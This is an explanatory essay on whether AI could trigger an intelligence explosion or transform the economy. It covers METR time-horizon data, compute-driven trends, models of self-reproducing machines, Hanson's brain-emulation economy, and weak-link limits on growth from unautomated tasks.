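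In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. METR got a similar outcome when it asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

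These tests are small, and some used models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, both their results and OpenAI's data indicate that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research.

### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

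*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is very fast, though slower than one METR employee expected. Early in 2026, the employee guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

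The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks such horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He puts the leading models' benchmark horizon at 80 per cent success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which cites the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and it implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9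 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

The bottom two rows of this table are a rough check, made by drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges.

| Agents working alone at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
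| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 per cent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has barely grown. But the 50 per cent horizon is more than two hours and has been doubling about every five months. It is also better supported, because it is close to the length of the tasks that OpenAI reported on, while the 80 per cent horizon requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. A high success rate is also sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

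The other figure in Naam's comparison, 26.7 hours, is weaker. It was converted from scores on a different index, and when METR measured the horizon directly in November, it found about the same length at only 50 per cent success. At that success rate, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data. The gap is still large, so Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an AI can work unaided on real research. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

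### Growing compute can produce the same trend

Two hypothetical AI companies could both report time horizons that double every four months. One triples its supply of chips every year and employs only human researchers. The other buys no more chips, but its AI researchers keep improving its algorithms. If chip deliveries stopped, the first company would slow down and the second would not, because the second company's own discoveries increase its research effort. Real companies combine the two approaches, and a time-horizon trend shows only their combined effect.

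Growth in computing power and ordinary improvements in algorithms may be enough to explain the recent trend in time horizons. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. Together they double "effective compute" every 3.7 months, since 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7. If horizons grew in proportion to effective compute, they would double at almost exactly the rate METR found, even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Nobody has shown that horizons do grow in this proportion, but because they might, the trend by itself is not evidence of a loop.

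AI progress could speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. One possible cause is that developers have recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic scoring is easiest. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November figure, equivalent to about tenfold growth a year, does not show that slowdown yet.

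The source of the gains can change too. OpenAI has released figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these figures hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. An improvement that large would speed up overall progress whether AI or people had made it possible.

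METR's researchers could see how Anthropic used compute, so their work there does more than identify a trend. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason progress sped up. But steady growth in compute may still account for much of the rate of progress, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips would not have that growth.

### How much stronger the loop would have to be

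In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their current pace, and that better AI may be necessary to keep progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

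The growth equation can show what his number would mean for the speed of research. If β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.5, AI must make research 41 per cent faster with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to keep the growth rate steady. A loop with a fifth of the required strength would make research only 7 per cent faster, and one with a tenth would make it less than 4 per cent faster.

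Such a loop would add to growth from other sources. If the numbers of chips and staff kept growing steadily, efficiency would grow 11 to 25 per cent faster in the long run than it would without the loop. In general, a loop at a fraction f of the required strength multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − f).

By the same rule, METR's figures for Anthropic imply a stronger loop. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by about 1.7. A lasting effect of that size requires a loop with about 40 per cent of the strength needed to sustain itself, so the loop would have to become two and a half times stronger. But the effect may not last, because a one-time speedup from a new tool also produces a burst of progress, which fades as the remaining problems get harder.

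The weakest assumption in using Naam's estimate as a forecast is that the loop will keep its present strength. People still choose the research problems and decide which results to pursue, and AI's effect could rise sharply once they no longer have to. In Tadepalli's model, extra chips become far more useful as the share of tasks left to people shrinks. The loop's present strength may therefore be a poor guide to its strength once it no longer depends on people.

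People who expect an explosion make a similar reply. One of them made it in a comment on Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which argues that AI's gains depend too heavily on extra compute to become self-sustaining. The commenter was defending *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. *AI 2027* assumes that research goes about five times faster once AI does all the coding, and 25 times faster only once AI is also as good as the best human researchers at everything else. The commenter expected automating coding alone to make research about three times faster.

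On this view, a twofold speed-up today is no reason to doubt a much larger one later. That reasonably answers Naam, but it also means a modest speed-up fits both theories. Evidence of a coming explosion would therefore have to show that AI is acquiring the skills it lacks, especially "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI had not acquired these skills by mid-2026.

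Some forecasters nevertheless changed their minds after METR's visit to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AI that can take over all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. METR had found no serious bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

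### What would change each side's mind

An explosion would look less likely if Anthropic's progress returned to its old pace while its use of AI kept rising. An early explosion would also look less likely if new models repeatedly failed to invent good training methods, or if adding more agents on the same chips achieved little.

A sceptic should take notice if agents begin to match human methods they have never seen, at a similar cost, if horizons in real research start growing as fast as those on benchmarks, or if staff productivity shows a large, genuine rise. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if AI were that useful.

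The most informative evidence would come from holding the supply of chips constant. A company could reserve a fixed number of chips for a team of AI systems doing AI research, and record how long the team took to double the efficiency of its algorithms and then to double it again. If people contributed the same amount each time and the second doubling came sooner, the loop would be gaining strength without new hardware. Several doublings, each faster than the last, would be strong evidence of this. If each doubling took longer than the one before, further progress would depend on more chips, and therefore on building more factories and power stations.

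## How machines that build machines could transform the economy without an intelligence explosion

In a standard economic model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling a country's machines and buildings doubles the cost of replacing worn-out ones but raises output by only 26 per cent, because the same number of people have to run them all.

If machines could do the workers' jobs too, including making more machines, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce about twice as much, and their owners could use the extra output to build more. AI would have to become good enough to do the work, but it wouldn't have to keep improving afterwards, so the process itself doesn't require an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

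### An economy that builds its own workers

Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case in one line:

Y = AK + BL

In the equation Y = AK + BL, Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital, and L is the number of workers. Each unit of capital produces A in a year, and each worker produces B. In an economy that made only machines, A would be the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The plus sign means that machines and workers add to output separately. Machines that need no workers, such as self-driving vans, can therefore accumulate even if the number of workers does not grow.

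Suppose A is 0.5, so that $100 worth of machines produces $50 worth of goods a year. The owners save 40 per cent of this, or $20, and buy new machines with it. Over the same year 5 per cent of the old machines wear out, a loss of $5. Capital grows by $15, or 15 per cent:

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.15

The table shows what happens if machines and workers each produce 50 units at the start, workers spend all their wages, and nobody invents anything.

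| Year | Capital | Output from machines | Output from workers | Labour's share | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 405 | 202 | 50 | 20% | 12.0% |
| 20 | 1,637 | 818 | 50 | 6% | 14.1% |
| 30 | 6,621 | 3,311 | 50 | 1.5% | 14.8% |

Total output grows 34-fold in thirty years, compared with 1.8-fold at 2 per cent a year. The growth rate rises only because the fast-growing part makes up more and more of the total. It settles at 15 per cent a year, so growth is exponential in the long run. That rate is half of what Davidson calls explosive, but the economy would double every five years and still change faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution.

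The result depends heavily on A. If owners save 40 per cent of what their machines produce, A must be at least 0.125 to replace the machines that wear out. Growth of 30 per cent would require either an A of 0.875 or a saving rate of 70 per cent.

A could also rise. If ordinary engineering made machines 2 per cent more productive each year, capital growth would rise from 15 per cent to about 25 per cent after twenty years and 35 per cent after thirty-five. Growth would then be explosive in the strict sense, though output would stay finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising A once machines no longer need workers. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving couldn't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people saved less as they got richer.

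### Land and other things that machines can't make

Machines need land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 per cent, and show what happens if it stays at 5:

output = A × K^0.95 × (land)^0.05

Each doubling of capital now reduces what a machine produces by about 3 per cent. In the worked example, growth would slow from 15 to 9 per cent by the time capital had grown a thousandfold, and would stop only after capital had grown about a trillionfold. If A rises, land makes growth exponential instead of explosive, but still fast. With A rising by 1 per cent a year, the economy would eventually grow 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when labour is the scarce input.

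The economy couldn't grow a trillionfold on Earth, so the 5 per cent share would have to rise long before then. Humanity uses energy less than a five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the ground. An economy that doubled every five years, with no gain in energy efficiency, would need all of that sunlight in about sixty years. Growth would therefore level off, at an output thousands of times today's. Workers might not benefit, because wages in the model fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is scarce.

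### How fast real factories could copy themselves

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly industry could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. Assuming no other new technology and no self-improving AI, he found that physical output could double about once a year.

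Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the costs one at a time for factories that run around the clock.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output goes into growth | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing things | 1.2 years |
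| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The economy in the worked example would take just under two years to double if its owners saved everything, so an A of 0.5 looks cautious by this measure. Making robots and their computing ten times as expensive only lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, because most of the cost of expanding industry is in buildings, machinery and metals. Energy is the tightest bottleneck, according to a later part of the series.

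These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted toward making machines. Construction would account for about 20 per cent of its output, up from 5 per cent today, and machinery for 17 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Binder expects the shift to take several years, partly because electricity generation would need about four years to double and another two to double again. The calculation counts goods without considering how much people would pay for them once they were plentiful.

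The boldest assumption is that the robots would be skilled enough to replace people. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would need spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to learn on the job, and could therefore also run machinery. That is plausible, but no such AI exists, and Binder says current systems aren't close. If a few tasks still needed people, those tasks could limit output no matter how many robots there were. Trammell and Korinek found little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that this kind of growth has begun.

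### Rising wages and expensive robots

Robots might replace human workers even if they never got cheaper. Suppose engineers can build a machine that does any job, but only at a very high price. As other technology improves, wages rise while the machine's price stays the same, until the machine costs less than a human worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually, as long as machines that can do all work can be built at some price.

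It could take a long time for building robots to become worthwhile. In the model, if a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, this happens when the equipment per worker is worth half as much as a robot. If a robot costs $1 million and each worker has $250,000 worth of equipment, growing by 2 per cent a year, it takes 35 years. If a robot costs $10 million, it takes about 150 years.

This argument doesn't require AI to keep getting better or cheaper, but someone still has to invent a machine that can do all the work. If only runaway self-improvement could produce one, an intelligence explosion would be necessary after all, and economics alone can't show whether that is the case. But people have led the research so far, and growth in computing power may explain much of AI's progress, so it is at least reasonable to expect that the same methods could go further.

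### Automating research without automating production

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is a more reliable way for AI to change the economy than automating research, which many people expect to be its main route. If people still have to make everything, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines to do research, but ideas also get harder to find. Progress then accelerates only if the returns to research (λ/β in Jones's equation) are above one, and one estimate for the whole economy is about a third.

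At that value, automating all research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third of the rate of population growth to a half. With the population growing 1 per cent a year, progress would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, too little for a new industrial revolution. Other estimates of the value are higher, at about 0.6 after allowing for differences in researchers' ability and about 5 for semiconductors, so automating research might still be enough on its own to transform the economy. Even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal if it brought forward the automation of production. Once production is automated, the model has a finite-time singularity even if machines contribute only modestly to research.

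Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue from American growth statistics that automating ordinary work will create more value than automating research and development (R&D). In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they report that labour productivity grew about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private firms' R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and adding publicly funded research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital.

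The United States spends about twenty times as much on other labour as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work for AI to take over. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate much of this work before it automates research, because research jobs involve more than reasoning. They classified 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and planning studies, and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs too. They call the result a "general automation explosion".

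The 20 per cent figure probably understates research's share of growth, because firms bought some of the extra capital after research had made it worth buying. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, each point of growth from research eventually brings about two-thirds of a point more through added capital, which raises research's share to roughly a third. Research also benefits firms that didn't pay for it, in ways the statistics may miss. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all the growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, 1 per cent more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for 1 per cent more labour.

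That comparison applies when there are enough AI workers to expand every kind of work by the same percentage. When AI workers are scarce, the gain per worker matters more, and it is higher in research. On the same generous assumption, research has half the effect of labour for about a twentieth of the spending, so each dollar spent on research has around ten times the effect. But much of the benefit goes to other firms, which gives a company less reason to use its AI for research.

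Governments may care about more than total output. Better chips, weapons and cyber defences could give a country far more power than cheaper shops and restaurants, even if those added more to its economy. AI researchers are also expensive to employ, few rules stop a company from replacing them, and they can test many of their ideas by trial and error. All this gives companies and states reasons to automate AI research early, but it doesn't show that transforming the economy would require it.

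### Loops through chips and robots

Erdil and Barnett argue against an intelligence explosion driven by software, because they expect a shortage of computing power to hold software progress back. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also considers feedback loops through chip technology and chip production. Both would ease that shortage, but chip production has the longest delays of the three loops because it needs new factories.

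Revenue can also drive a chip feedback loop, with people doing all the research. A company sells the work of its AI systems, spends the revenue on chips, and runs more AI systems on them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that leading AI companies' computing power has grown about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Better algorithms probably explain some of that revenue growth, so the figures don't show how strong the loop is, but the history of chips is encouraging. From 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold, or almost five doublings of power for each doubling of investment.

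Without robots, this loop would eventually produce more digital experts than offices could use, and another chip would then earn less than it cost. Robots would let AI build the factories, power stations and chip plants that further growth needs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. In a growth model from Epoch AI, general-purpose robots at under $10,000 each would make output grow 30 per cent a year.

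In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case that a self-reinforcing loop could be stronger in physical industry than in software. One good reason to think so is that copying a factory requires no discovery. A second factory with its own robots can produce about as much as the first even if nobody has learned anything new, whereas a software loop may stop when researchers can't find better algorithms.

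80,000 Hours expects the slower loops to take five to twenty years, while a software explosion might take months. Some people expect only the slower loops. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, said on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that an intelligence explosion isn't plausible. They still expect the economy to double every year or two, but not until 2045 or later. Epoch AI's model of automation, GATE, also adds about 30 percentage points to yearly growth, but *On not feeling the AGI* objects that it leaves out regulation, law and social resistance, which may determine what happens without an intelligence explosion.

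These loops make it harder to say what counts as an intelligence explosion. Selling AI's work to buy more chips of the same design adds more AI without making it more capable. If AI designs better chips, and those chips help create an AI that is a better designer, that is Good's loop working through hardware. A real economy would probably do both.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed example of rapid growth from minds no better than ours. It relies on brain emulations, or "ems". Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a computer model of its cells, which would think and behave much like the person scanned. Training one em as a lawyer and copying the file a million times would produce a million trained lawyers. Hanson expects fast growth because factories could make labour as quickly as they make other capital (*Brain emulation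 economies*, 2015).

An earlier paper puts numbers on machine workers in general. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumed that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and that the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 per cent a year. Human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02, and other capital 0.5. Yearly growth in per cent is then

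(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

When computers can do human jobs, they take over labour's weight, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

In one economic model, computers get cheaper and take over each job when they become better value than human workers, so machine intelligence has no single date of invention. The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months, or to 27 months if humans keep some jobs.

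Nearly all the acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same growth rate as before machines took over. To keep his estimates conservative, Hanson assumed that doubling every input would raise output by only about 70 per cent. Trammell and Korinek's basic model has no such penalty, so it can grow quickly even with technology frozen. The whole argument therefore depends heavily on how much crowding, scarce land and other limits hold back output as economies grow. The low share of income going to natural resources suggests that Hanson's penalty is too severe for now.

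Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects much faster growth, with the economy doubling every few weeks. He bases this estimate on the history of growth and how long factories take to produce their own mass, but it has much weaker support than a doubling time of about a year. In Binder's calculations, even free labour and factories that never stop give a doubling time of six months. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a range of four to eight months if industry adapts its methods to robots. Doubling in weeks would require new ways of making things. These may be possible, since a fruit fly can build a body and a brain in about a week, but nobody knows how to run a factory that way.

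Hanson largely rules out an intelligence explosion by assumption. In his scenario, engineers can copy brains and make small adjustments, but they don't understand brains well enough to usefully redesign them, and other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. Innovation continues but contributes less to growth than it does now. Human wages collapse because ems (brain emulations) work for little more than the cost of their hardware, and people live off their investments.

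In Hanson's scenario, however, typical ems think a thousand times faster than people. He argues that speed adds little to growth, but in one calendar year such an em would have a thousand years to study how brains work. It's hard to see why ems would leave their own design alone for long. Hanson himself extrapolates that their era would last only a year or two before something else replaced it. The scenario shows that growth could take off before anyone improves on the human mind, but an intelligence explosion might still follow soon afterwards.

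### The sense in which this is still a singularity

Hanson calls this kind of change a singularity, but he uses the word differently from Good, Vinge or the mathematicians. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, he defines it as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and counts the arrival of farming and of industry as earlier examples. Machines that can do most mental tasks as well as people would be enough to cause another singularity, however slowly their intelligence improved.

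The historical evidence comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits the growth of the world economy with three exponential curves, for hunting, farming and industry. In this model, the growth rate stays steady for a long time and then jumps to a new steady rate, whereas Roodman fitted much the same history with a single accelerating curve that goes to infinity. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, so the two jumps multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and 60. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson's essay gives a range of a week to a month. Two jumps are very little evidence for how large a third would be, or even that there will be one.

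An economy of self-reproducing machines need not be a singularity in the older senses. If technology stays fixed, its output never becomes infinite. It also need not bring Vinge's horizon, beyond which the future can't be predicted, since Hanson wrote a book of predictions about life after such a transformation. It would clearly be a singularity by Hanson's definition, but that definition also covers the Industrial Revolution. The claim that the economy can't be transformed without a singularity is then almost true by definition, and it doesn't settle whether AI must first learn to improve itself.

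## Why a few unautomated tasks can limit the whole economy

Machines that build machines can free an economy from its dependence on workers only if they can do every job. In the weak-link model, even if machines can do nearly every job, the few left to people can hold output far below what full automation would allow.

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses but too few nurses can treat only as many patients as the nurses can look after.

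The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this kind in 1993. It was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

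### What free software would be worth

The model gives a simple formula for how much the economy gains when some tasks become free and unlimited. Let F be the output of those tasks and R the output of all the others. The formula used earlier for vans and drivers gives total output, Y:

Y^ρ = aF^ρ + bR^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a and b are constants for how important each group is. Let s be the share of income that the F tasks earn today. In a competitive market, s equals aF^ρ divided by Y^ρ, and the other tasks earn the rest:

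1 − s = bR^ρ / Y^ρ

Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, so F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. Only the R term remains, and it equals 1 − s times the old Y^ρ. Taking the root of both sides gives

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI made software free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. Doing the same for half the economy would double output.

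| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The tenfold gain from automating 90 per cent of the economy would be transformative if it arrived within a few decades. Spread over thirty years, it would add about 8 percentage points to annual growth. At 2 per cent a year, output takes 116 years to grow tenfold. The gain doesn't require a singularity, since AI could reach that level of automation through ordinary engineering and then stop improving. The output of the automated tasks wouldn't have to be unlimited either, since a hundredfold increase would already raise total output about ninefold.

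The size of the gain depends on σ, though. According to Conversable Economist, Jones estimates in the published version of his essay that replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 per cent. The formula gives that answer if σ is 0.2. At that value, even free and unlimited work in 90 per cent of the economy would not double output.

The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which means that the people AI replaces do no other work. If all income were wages and everyone could do every job equally well, the displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks and raise the output of those tasks too. Automating 90 per cent of the economy would then raise total output a hundredfold at a σ of 0.5, and 27-fold at 0.3. Real workers can't switch jobs so easily, and more nurses also need more hospitals, so the true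 gain should lie between the two calculations. That range is very wide, and a forecast that uses only the lower end implicitly assumes mass unemployment.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a weak-link model to work out what automation has contributed to American growth. Unless a later version is mentioned, the figures below come from the 29 March 2026 version, which they label preliminary.

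In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. Because the two cost the same at that point, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task while people hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti give the example of graduates, who are probably not much better today at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than they were in 1950.

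What they want to explain is total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more capital don't account for. Its growth is

baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American private business between 1950 and 2023, growth was roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.2 per cent a year. The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else, is close to zero, so nearly all the growth comes from machines.

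Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already did but never take over any others. Those tasks become so cheap that machines' share of income falls to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 per cent as it did. Further improvements in those tasks barely affect total output, and at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth would disappear.

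I would be easy to put too much weight on that number.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, machines' advantage over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 per cent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Growth seems to have depended heavily on giving machines new tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

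The estimates also show why "90 per cent automated" is ambiguous, since it could refer to tasks or to income. By this count, machines do about 81 per cent of tasks but account for only 42 per cent of income, because automated tasks have become cheap. The s in the formula is a share of income.

### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, which machines also help to do. They run the model at two speeds.

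In the slow simulation, AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 (a finite-time singularity) unless some essential tasks always need people.

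These numbers have changed from draft to draft. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected that incomes in 2060 would be 19 per cent above the old trend. Slides that Jones presented on 1 May show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast simulation, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that a later draft dates this to 2040. Across the drafts, growth accelerates in both simulations, but even in the fast one the explosion takes decades because people still do some of the essential work.

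Even the slow simulation can lead to very fast growth in the long run. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero, growth eventually approaches 19 per cent a year, but it ends up near 0.5 per cent if people always keep 3 per cent of the tasks. The two paths are practically identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics during that time which one the economy was on.

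### Evidence for weak links

Jones and Tonetti find that computing's share of income in private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as the weak-link model predicts. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper and more plentiful.

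This is good evidence about past computers but weaker evidence about AI. Computers that could only calculate left most jobs to people, but if a computer could do the rest of an accountant's work, employers could spend the accountant's salary on it instead. The data also come from a 2024 release, which is too early to include most of the recent spending on AI.

Studies of capital and labour also support a low σ. Jones and Tonetti cite an average estimate of 0.3 from a literature review and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. On this reading, 0.5 is a fairly high value for σ and 0.75 is too high.

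Scientific research may have weak links too. If AI speeds up the early stages, such as thinking of hypotheses, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Researchers who think of experiments faster than they can run them end up with a longer list of untested ideas, but not many more results.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking will be the last weak link, and that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that is essential human oversight will prevent a singularity. That may be right, but if the 99 per cent were a share of income, the formula would still allow output to rise between threefold and a hundredfold, depending on σ. How much oversight is essential is also partly a choice, and companies and governments may choose to do less of it as it becomes the most expensive part of the work.

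### Limits on what people want to buy

The same limit can come from demand. Suppose AI makes tax advice, films and graphic design free. People have only so many evenings to watch films and only one tax return a year, so eventually they want no more of these things, even for free. They spend what they save on housing, restaurants and care for their parents.

A single household that saved half its budget this way could buy twice as much of everything else. If every household saved that much, but builders and carers produced no more than before, people would mostly bid up the price of houses and care. The goods that had become cheap would make up a shrinking share of spending, so further improvements in them would add less and less to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

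Demand can create a weak link even where machines could do the work. Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, in sport, music and the arts. If spectators want to watch human tennis players, a robot with a better serve can't replace them. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because customers are paying for human involvement.

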